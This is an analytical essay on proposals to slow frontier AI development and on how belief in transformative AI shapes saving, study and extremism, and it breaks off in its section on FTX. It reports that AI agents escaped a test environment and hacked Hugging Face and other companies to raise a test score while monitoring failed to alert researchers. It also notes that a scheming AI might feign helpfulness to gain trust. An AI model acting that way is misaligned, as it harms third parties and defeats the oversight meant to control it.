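In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Like a company making an if-then commitment, they were preparing for a possible slowdown without deciding to slow down.

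In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for preparing early for a possible AI slowdown, which would require cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. Without that preparation, he says, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

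In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons he changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

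His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would limit the pace of development together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. In November he proposed a law with five elements:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
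- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI company.
- After training a much more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait longer.
- The government can block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

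VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman doubt that alignment is enough, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

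### How much time would the waiting period buy?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period. The table gives median estimates, which Lifland considers highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
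|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for a delay of one or two years. Gould and Bostock use the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's.

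The pause had benefits besides delay. It helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Some of that work might have happened anyway, but a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive doesn't measure any of it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. The comparison seems fair about the size of the step, but it leaves out other AI developers.

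Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland are both cautious, but they too disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei hopes for great progress in a year or two, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to get the risk very low. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese government would pull ahead. Lifland says this lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks are needed. If it is less than a year, even Amodei's more modest goal would require China to slow down too.

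### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect big companies from smaller competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the rules impose fixed costs, which a large company selling a single family of models can absorb but businesses making many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

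Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers from regulation would therefore solve the cost problem but leave this danger. Legislators could reduce both the cost and the danger by basing the rules on what a model can do instead of who made it, though somebody would still have to pay for the testing.

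The waiting period is harder to describe as regulatory capture, because it applies only to frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A start-up that is far behind doesn't have to wait and gains time to catch up.

Amodei also wants any federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted legal protection would usually ask for the opposite.

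In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they didn't, he said, people would know they were after regulatory capture or playing an election-season trick. But refusing wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may see no point in doing it alone. Anthropic has since slowed down a little.

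### Is the race a coordination problem?

The employees who signed the July statement said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both slowed down than if both raced. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is company A's and the second is company B's.

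| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races, B does the same, and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

A law that took 2 units from any company that raced would solve the problem. Racing would then be worth 2 against a slow rival and −1 against a racing one, so slowing down would be better in both cases. Both companies should want this law, because it would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3. It would fail if inspectors caught only a quarter of offenders, since the expected fine would be half a unit and racing would again be the better choice. This is one reason to put evaluators inside the companies, which Amodei calls the key step for checking whether anyone is keeping a promise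 to slow down.

Companies that fear a catastrophe enough might slow down without the threat of a fine. Suppose racing against a slow rival were worth only 2 instead of 4, because even the winner would be in danger. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. Inspections that both companies trusted would be enough to get them to slow down.

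In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about the AI race, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. He suspected that others might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. He compared competing with these developers to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call defecting.

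In the next table, A has the same preferences as before, but B thinks the danger is imaginary.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

B now gets 3 if both companies race and only 1 if both slow down, so it won't sign a voluntary agreement. The fine of 2 would also have to rise to more than 3 to work, and B would lobby against it. If A slows down alone, B's payoff rises from 3 to 4. Karnofsky imagines such companies being delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win.

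A's best policy therefore differs between the two cases. In the first, A should press for an agreement with inspections and can expect B to sign. In the second, A has to persuade legislators to overrule B or convince B that the danger is real, and meanwhile it has a reason to keep racing. Karnofsky still said he saw no way to get the risk really low unless governments played an important role and everyone had to follow the same rules.

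The case for continuing to race depends on A's payoff of 1 when both companies race, which assumes that a careful competitor does some good. If A's presence mostly makes B hurry, that payoff could be −1, and A should drop out even though B won't. Amodei offers recruiting as evidence that Anthropic does good. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate. He adds that some recruits may praise a practice mainly because they think it will help them get the job.

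Since Karnofsky's interview, the companies have moved towards the first table, at least in what they say. On September 12, 2026, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours. But an endorsement is easy to give, and even a company that wanted to race would benefit from promising to slow down if everybody else did. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

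Governments look more like company B. Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China, although Amodei mentions that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American government, which would have to make American companies slow down, also prefers to press ahead. As long as it does, an agreement among companies can have only a limited effect.

### Reforming institutions instead

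Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI could transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They say many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, a view they call technological determinism.

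Suppose it takes two years to design a new drug and eight more to test it, get it approved and persuade doctors to use it. An AI that designs the drug in an afternoon shortens the process from ten years to eight. To go faster, a country would have to improve its trials and its regulators. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms like these, but they don't want simply to discard existing institutions, which they value as a source of stability. They also want society to become more resilient.

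If society takes years to adopt AI, racing and halting are both less useful than they seem. A six-month lead matters little if the leader needs five years to put the technology to use, because the rival will have caught up by then. A general halt would delay the benefits, and slow adoption already gives society some time to adapt. This view is compatible with some of the rules Amodei proposes, such as testing and outside evaluation.

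But bottlenecks may not protect people from misaligned AI. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test hacked other companies without needing a regulator's approval. AI research also has fewer outside bottlenecks than medicine, because a company can run most of its experiments on its own computers. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

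The dispute over pace rests on a disagreement about what AI is. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people may be about to create the second advanced species ever, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. If AI remains a tool, it can change the world only as fast as its users do, a limit that wouldn't apply to AI that can act on its own.

### What evidence would help to decide?

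The most useful evidence on alignment would be whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. If they do, and developers can predict how a new model will behave, the case for slowing down becomes weaker. It becomes stronger if incidents like the one at OpenAI keep happening at companies that have taken precautions against them.

A period without AI misbehavior would be only limited evidence of safety. Karnofsky pointed out that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. Researchers would therefore need ways to check a model's aims that don't depend on catching it misbehaving.

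The argument for racing China depends on how far ahead the United States is and on whether China would slow down as part of a deal. The US government could test the second point by offering a small agreement that both sides can check, such as inspections of a few large data centres. If China refused or cheated, the United States would have more reason to race, but if China complied, they could try a larger agreement. Until one side makes a serious offer, neither will have good evidence about what the other would accept.

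Researchers could test Kapoor and colleagues' view by measuring how long a new AI ability takes to change what people do. If AI could do most office work for several years while employment and output barely changed, that would be strong evidence for their view. They would have to reconsider if faster AI research quickly led to faster progress in medicine, manufacturing and weapons. They have founded a nonprofit, STABL, partly because they think people need more evidence about bottlenecks and self-improving AI.

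The evidence on whether to hurry or slow down may come too late to inform the decision. It could take years to see how quickly institutions adapt, and the clearest proof that alignment is hard might be a disaster. A government that waits for certainty is in effect choosing the present pace. Governments could start by placing outside evaluators in AI companies to find out how well alignment methods are working and how much AI is speeding up research, since cautious people, hawks and reformers all need to know both.

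## Should the belief change how people save, study and live?

Few people decide how quickly a company or country develops AI, but everyone who believes AI makes this century pivotal must decide whether to pay into a pension. Some must also decide whether to stay at university or have a child.

### What believers have done

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into the retirement account he opened as an engineer at Google for about ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Elon Musk also sees no need to save for retirement, but he expects a good outcome. He predicts that AI will create so much abundance that savings won't matter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

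Other cases are more drastic. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, by the Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026), reprints a Business Insider article about people who work on AI. In it, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he has less money each year than the year before. A safety researcher who goes by Henry has sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, gives a third of his income to AI safety groups, and is building a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, including three years' food. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared she might not live to graduate.

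Journalists look for striking cases, so these don't show how common such choices are. The surveys don't either, because they mostly ask about jobs and money. In a survey by the pension company TIAA, 51% of Gen Z said AI threatened their ability to save, against 40% of all respondents (Fore, 2026, *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation*). Much of their worry was about lost earnings, which is a reason to save more. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also finds that young adults are worried about jobs. When Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they would stop saving, about 94% of roughly 200 replies were no (Briefly, *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*). Those readers chose to reply, so the figure is weak evidence about anyone else.

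### Would a believer still save?

Suppose a 35-year-old American spends $50,000 a year, has saved nothing and plans to retire in 30 years. The average retiree gets $2,095 a month from Social Security (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement Because He's Afraid*). That is about $25,000 a year, half of what this person spends now. Suppose also that an extra dollar does twice as much good for someone with half as much to spend. The table shows the value of saving a first dollar, with the value of spending it today set at 1. The returns and future incomes are invented.

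| Scenario | $1 grows to | Good done by each dollar then | Value of saving $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life continues | $4.32 (5% a year) | 2 | 8.6 |
| AI makes everyone ten times richer | $4.32 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AI destroys jobs but rewards owners of capital | $7.61 (7% a year) | 2 | 15.2 |
| Catastrophe | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose this person gives catastrophe a 50% chance, general wealth 25%, ordinary life 15% and mass job loss 10%. Saving the first dollar is then worth about 2.9 times as much as spending it. For someone who puts catastrophe at 80% and ordinary life at 20%, it is still worth 1.7 times as much. A commenter on Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, likewise argues that a person with an 80% chance of dying in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them.

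On these figures, optimism can be a better reason to stop saving than pessimism. Someone who gives general wealth a 90% chance, and ordinary life and catastrophe 5% each, gets only 0.8 from saving a dollar.

Soares is close to the dividing line. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each decade, it has a one in eight chance of surviving three. Even if life is ordinary whenever people survive, a saved dollar is worth only about 1.1 times as much as one spent now, and Soares thinks the odds are worse than that. But humanity has survived so far, and anyone who stopped saving $5,000 a year when he did would now be about $63,000 poorer, assuming a 5% return.

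Other assumptions could reverse the result too. Retirement savings are worth less to people on low incomes, whose state pension may replace most of their pay, and to people who already have plenty saved. Someone with high-interest debts should usually pay those first. In the scenario where everyone gets rich, the result also depends heavily on what happens to investments. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to take the family trip to Italy now, because the same money will add less to their lives in 2040 if AI goes well and nothing if it kills them. In a reply, a commenter imagines $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040, with far better things to buy. That growth would be a strong reason to postpone the trip, though the commenter admits that capital might be worth nothing by then.

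A believer may still have reason to save less than other people. Each extra dollar saved does less good than the one before. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposes estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. If that chance is 50%, someone who would normally save 15% of their income would save 7.5%. A standard economic model, in which each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction and savings are useless once the AI arrives, gives about 8%, so Denkenberger's rule is a good approximation.

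The weakness in the case against saving is its assumption that savings will become useless. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up significant savings because AI may make wages collapse. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is optimistic about AI and has invested in it through an index fund, which would gain from a boom and still be useful without one. Savings also help people act on the belief. In its career advice, Cold Takes says that being financially able to change jobs when an opportunity comes up is worth a lot of effort.

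Retirement accounts also tie up money less than they seem to. If an employer matches a worker's $1 contribution, the worker has $2. Withdrawing it early and paying the usual 10% American penalty would still leave $1.80 before income tax, provided the worker has stayed long enough to keep the match and the plan allows the withdrawal. A commenter on *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argues that a Roth account, funded from taxed income, beats an ordinary taxable account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because they can withdraw their contributions at any time.

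### Is it worth finishing a degree?

A student has less time at stake than a saver, but the calculation looks similar. Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes the argument that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college shortens an already short career.

Suppose a student has two years of a degree left, at $10,000 a year in fees. They could leave now and earn $40,000 a year, or graduate and earn $70,000. Finishing costs $100,000 in fees and lost pay, and then brings in an extra $30,000 a year. If all paid work ends three years from now, the student loses $70,000 by finishing. If work continues for 40 years, they gain about $1 million. Ignoring interest, finishing pays off on average if the chance that work continues for 40 years is above roughly 6%.

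AI might shrink the advantage of having a degree without ending work. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a student who expects to graduate in 2028 worries that computer science graduates will face fierce competition for jobs even if AI improves no further. If the extra pay from a degree were half as large, the threshold would rise to about 15%. If the extra pay vanished, the degree would be a poor investment even without a catastrophe. A student in that position has a better reason to change subject than to drop out.

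The case for leaving university is strongest when a student has a rare opportunity that will expire, particularly if they want to reduce the danger and not just earn money before it arrives. If the university allows a leave of absence, the student can take the opportunity without giving up the degree.

### Children and health

Having children is harder to treat this way because people can't do it partially, and those who wait for more evidence may wait too long. In the comments on *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, one reader says they won't have children because they wouldn't want the children to die early. Julia Wise, who has children, asks in *Raising children on the eve of AI* whether having them is fair to them. But she also fears being a "crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal future, as past groups did when they wrongly expected the world to change.

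Whether AI is a reason not to have children depends on a moral judgement as well as a forecast, since someone could think that ten happy years are better than none. I think people who want children, and who believe those children would have a good chance of growing up, have little reason to decide against it because of AI. There is a real reason for someone who thinks an early death is both very likely and worse than never living.

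The implication for health is simpler. People who expect AI to bring medicine that greatly extends lives should be more careful than their neighbours. If medicine in 2040 will add 50 years to people's lives, raising the chance of dying before then by one percentage point takes away half a year of expected life, on top of the usual loss. 不懂经 passes on a rumour that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they think AI will soon cure cancer, which is the wrong conclusion even if they are right about the cure.

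### Does the belief make people give up?

Critics argue that believing in a coming catastrophe leads to despair. This is separate from the philosophical worry that nobody can tell which actions help, since a person can know what to do and still feel too hopeless to do it.

The best evidence on beliefs about the end of the world comes from *End of world beliefs are common*, by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey of 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups. About a third of the Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime. Respondents said how soon they thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much influence they felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each then answered questions about one type of danger, such as environmental or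 technological risks.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near supported more extreme action to prevent disaster, such as spending a massive share of the national budget on it or imposing martial law. Those who thought humans would cause the end considered the dangers more serious. Those who expected a divine power to cause it were less supportive of prevention. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who felt they had some control were also more willing to accept dramatic government intervention.

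People who fear AI usually think the danger is near, man-made and at least partly avoidable, so these results count against the idea that their belief leads to resignation, but don't refute it. The survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, and supporting a policy takes much less effort than working for one. People also tell pollsters things they don't act on. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8% of respondents expected the apocalypse that December, yet few seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them.

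*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) measured effort as well as opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short climate interventions or to read a passage of literature. Participants could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

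"Doom and gloom" messages raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But they appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, and they reduced support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. One explanation is that a frightening problem makes a small contribution seem futile.

Another possible explanation is that people ran out of patience. The tree-planting task came last, and the interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy one wasn't among them. People who were willing to share information also tended to plant more trees, so sharing didn't seem to replace effort. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found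 messages that motivate people, but telling people their carbon footprint didn't motivate them.

These results carry over to AI only loosely. Reading a message for a few minutes is very different from holding a belief for years, and most participants already accepted that climate change was a serious threat. Planting a tree also makes a small but certain contribution, while someone worried about AI often can't tell whether an action helps at all, which could make AI more discouraging than climate change. The safest lesson for campaigners is that a warning that spreads widely may not lead anyone to act, so they should test whether people take the step they ask for, such as contacting a representative.

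Some believers keep making an effort despite their gloom. Soares told his interviewer that he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe and doesn't think it's inevitable. One person who answered *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving, but spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into AI work. But people who have given up are less likely to write about it, so such accounts can't show how many have.

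### Working and living at a normal pace

Sceptics sometimes ask why proponents work normal hours and have hobbies and children if they really believe this century is pivotal. Karnofsky's advice is "Jog, don't sprint." Overwork damages judgement, and he also thinks nobody should try to feel the full stakes all the time, because they are too high for anyone to take in. He believes that many of history's most important positive events came from people with jobs that suited them and some balance in their lives.

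Long hours may not produce more work. Someone who works 60-hour weeks for a year and then needs six months off has worked the same number of hours as someone who worked 40-hour weeks for all eighteen months. A sprint makes more sense for a task with a real deadline a few weeks away, but a person who expects AI in 2027 can't be sure that 2027 is the deadline.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, likewise recommends living a normal life and avoiding drastic, irreversible changes. This is good for people's mental health, preserves their friendships and professional contacts, and leaves them prepared if the future turns out to be normal. Wise's essay quotes C.S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. Wise adds that the passage undervalues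 trying hard to prevent the disaster. Soares's version is "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

People with no special opportunity to influence AI may reasonably change very little. Jeff Kaufman writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he is raising his children for roughly the world of the recent past, though he expects the future to be different. He reasons that if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, his private choices outside work will hardly matter. They matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet, so he plans for that.

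This reasoning is sound for the cases it covers, but it omits the scenario in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them alive but poor. Private choices would matter a great deal then. Kaufman himself thinks career choice deserves hard thought, and someone whose work AI could soon do has good reason to keep more savings than their parents did.

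## Does the belief lead people to reckless or extreme acts?

Someone who believes AI makes this century pivotal may still pay into a pension and live much as before. Critics worry about believers who change how they live, because the belief could seem to excuse almost any act.

### If the whole future is at stake

Greaves and colleagues give a figure of 100 trillion future people. With that many lives at stake, an act that killed a million people would save lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Nobody could measure so small a reduction, so nobody could prove that the act had not achieved it. By the same reasoning, an even smaller reduction would justify a lie or a broken promise.

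In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres argued, as Singer reports it, that looking at everything in terms of extinction shrinks other problems to almost nothing and gives people a reason to do nearly anything that might help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. Singer compared this to Marx's view of communism as the goal of all human history, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer didn't accuse Karnofsky or anyone like him of wanting atrocities. But Marx never imagined that a regime would terrorise people in his name, so the good intentions of the first believers offer little protection.

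In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp blame expected-value calculation itself, because human dignity can't be measured and added up. The calculation therefore either leaves dignity out or lets a large enough number override it.

Readers of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his argument would also count against other causes, including his own early campaign for farm animals. A person who grasped how many billions of these animals suffer might use this to justify terrible acts. They argued that any morality that ranks problems has one at the top, and a fanatic can use it as an excuse. Another reader thought Singer could just as well have compared longtermism with movements that taught people to care about a wider circle of others.

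These are fair replies to the comparison with Marxism. But other considerations can sometimes outweigh the number of farm animals at stake, whereas no ordinary harm could outweigh 100 trillion lives. A third reader pointed out that some moral views might stop this calculation because they forbid atrocities on principle, while a strict utilitarian avoids them only because they usually turn out badly.

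### What else an extremist has to believe

A person can accept that this century is pivotal and never consider an extreme act. To get from one to the other, they need at least four more premises:

- Only totals count. No right or promise matters except through its effect on the sum of good and harm.
- The act will help. The person is confident that it makes the future better, after allowing for everyone's reaction to it.
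- They may act alone. They don't need permission from the law, or agreement from people who share their fears.
- Time is short. They can't wait for persuasion, elections or better evidence.

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (September 2022), Karnofsky rejected the claim that only totals count. He considers it a terrible idea to put everything else aside to maximise one thing unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good they try to maximise, and they disagree about it. Some think the future is better the more people it contains, and others think nearly the opposite. He also thinks honesty is good in itself as well as useful, and says he would have trouble accepting an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound.

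One answer is that a competent maximiser would keep promises anyway, because people work better with those they trust. Karnofsky doubts that this argument would convince everyone, and a dishonest minority can do great damage. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members and 200 of them lie for the cause, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a public scandal. Each liar can reasonably think their own risk is small, but the chance of at least one scandal in a year is about 87%.

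Someone who believes the whole future is at stake can argue for a crime even while doubting that it would help. If an act has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is still 2% of the whole future, which outweighs any ordinary crime. Doubt stops this argument only if the act might be at least as likely to do harm as to help. Violence and fraud probably are, because they discredit the people who warn about AI and make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, which any agreement to slow down would require.

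Many proponents also reject acting alone, partly because of the unilateralist's curse, under which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. But many do accept the short deadline, which weakens another restraint, the need to protect one's reputation for decades of further work. Someone who thinks everything will be over by 2028 may not care what people think of them in 2035.

Karnofsky believed in 2022 that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers, though he credited this to their being moderate people, not to their ideas. He was nervous about circles where people showed off how extreme they were willing to be. A commenter thought the pressure against being extreme was stronger, since most people want to be liked and to live normal lives.

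### The dispute over pivotal acts

Yudkowsky and his colleagues use the term "pivotal act" for a single step that ends the danger from AI, or at least makes a good outcome far more likely. Arbital's *Pivotal act* deliberately excludes small improvements, such as raising the chance of success from 50% to 51%. A pivotal act need not involve force. In one of Arbital's examples, people use a limited AI to copy fifty researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster, which would give them decades or centuries to work on alignment.

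Supporters of the controversial version argue that AI could kill everyone unless its developers align it extremely carefully, and that if the first group to build safe AI leaves other projects alone, one of them will eventually build unsafe AI. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts both premises but not the conclusion. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he writes that he had heard the argument from dozens of people and had met at least a dozen who meant it seriously. He answers that a company building such powerful AI would develop other surprising abilities first, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI.

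Critch thinks that even planning such an act does harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and they might soon distrust each other too. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and safety, and would race harder. If the company got the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. He agrees that humanity should have an emergency way to shut down runaway AI, but thinks AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to build it.

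In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel from the same year, Critch suggests that several states and companies could each build part of such a system. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to control a system that could shut down computers anywhere, and decide what to do about countries that refused to let it monitor theirs. His own example of a pivotal act was destroying the world's AI chips, which he said he chose in order to be frank about how scary such acts are.

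Yudkowsky is right that Critch's proposal also needs force, but it matters who can authorise it. States that act under a treaty have to persuade other states first, and their courts and voters may restrain them. A company acting alone would rely on its own opinion that its AI was aligned, and a mistake about that could cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

Some people who once defended pivotal acts now prefer international agreements. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban that states would enforce by air strike if necessary. This policy is extreme because it could start a war, but he proposed it in public and governments can refuse it. His 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with the idea that all government rests on violence, but draws an important distinction between two kinds of violence.

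### Does believing in a race make companies careless?

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence, so he doesn't expect them to carry out a pivotal act. He worries instead about ordinary negligence. In September 2026 he argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer.

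OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were running with reduced safeguards at the time. The models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. One OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

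All this supports the charge of carelessness, but there is much less evidence about motive. Newport believes OpenAI was desperate for progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, and says his conversations with sources connected to the companies have strengthened this view. He allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added pressure. OpenAI says it runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need, which a cautious company would also want to know. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent", though this doesn't rule out negligence.

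A commenter on Newport's post said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 and models from Meta had also escaped from test environments. If so, commercial pressure and the difficulty of containing capable models may do more to explain these escapes than any belief about humanity's fate. Researchers could test Newport's charge by comparing the precautions taken by companies that face similar competition but have leaders with different views about AI.

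The belief can also make people more careful. The incident helped persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs in response. Newport's charge therefore fits the competition frame much better than the caution frame, which gives a company a reason not to cut corners.

### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his Future Fund paid for work on AI risk. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A year later, a jury convicted him of a fraud that cost customers billions of dollars, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

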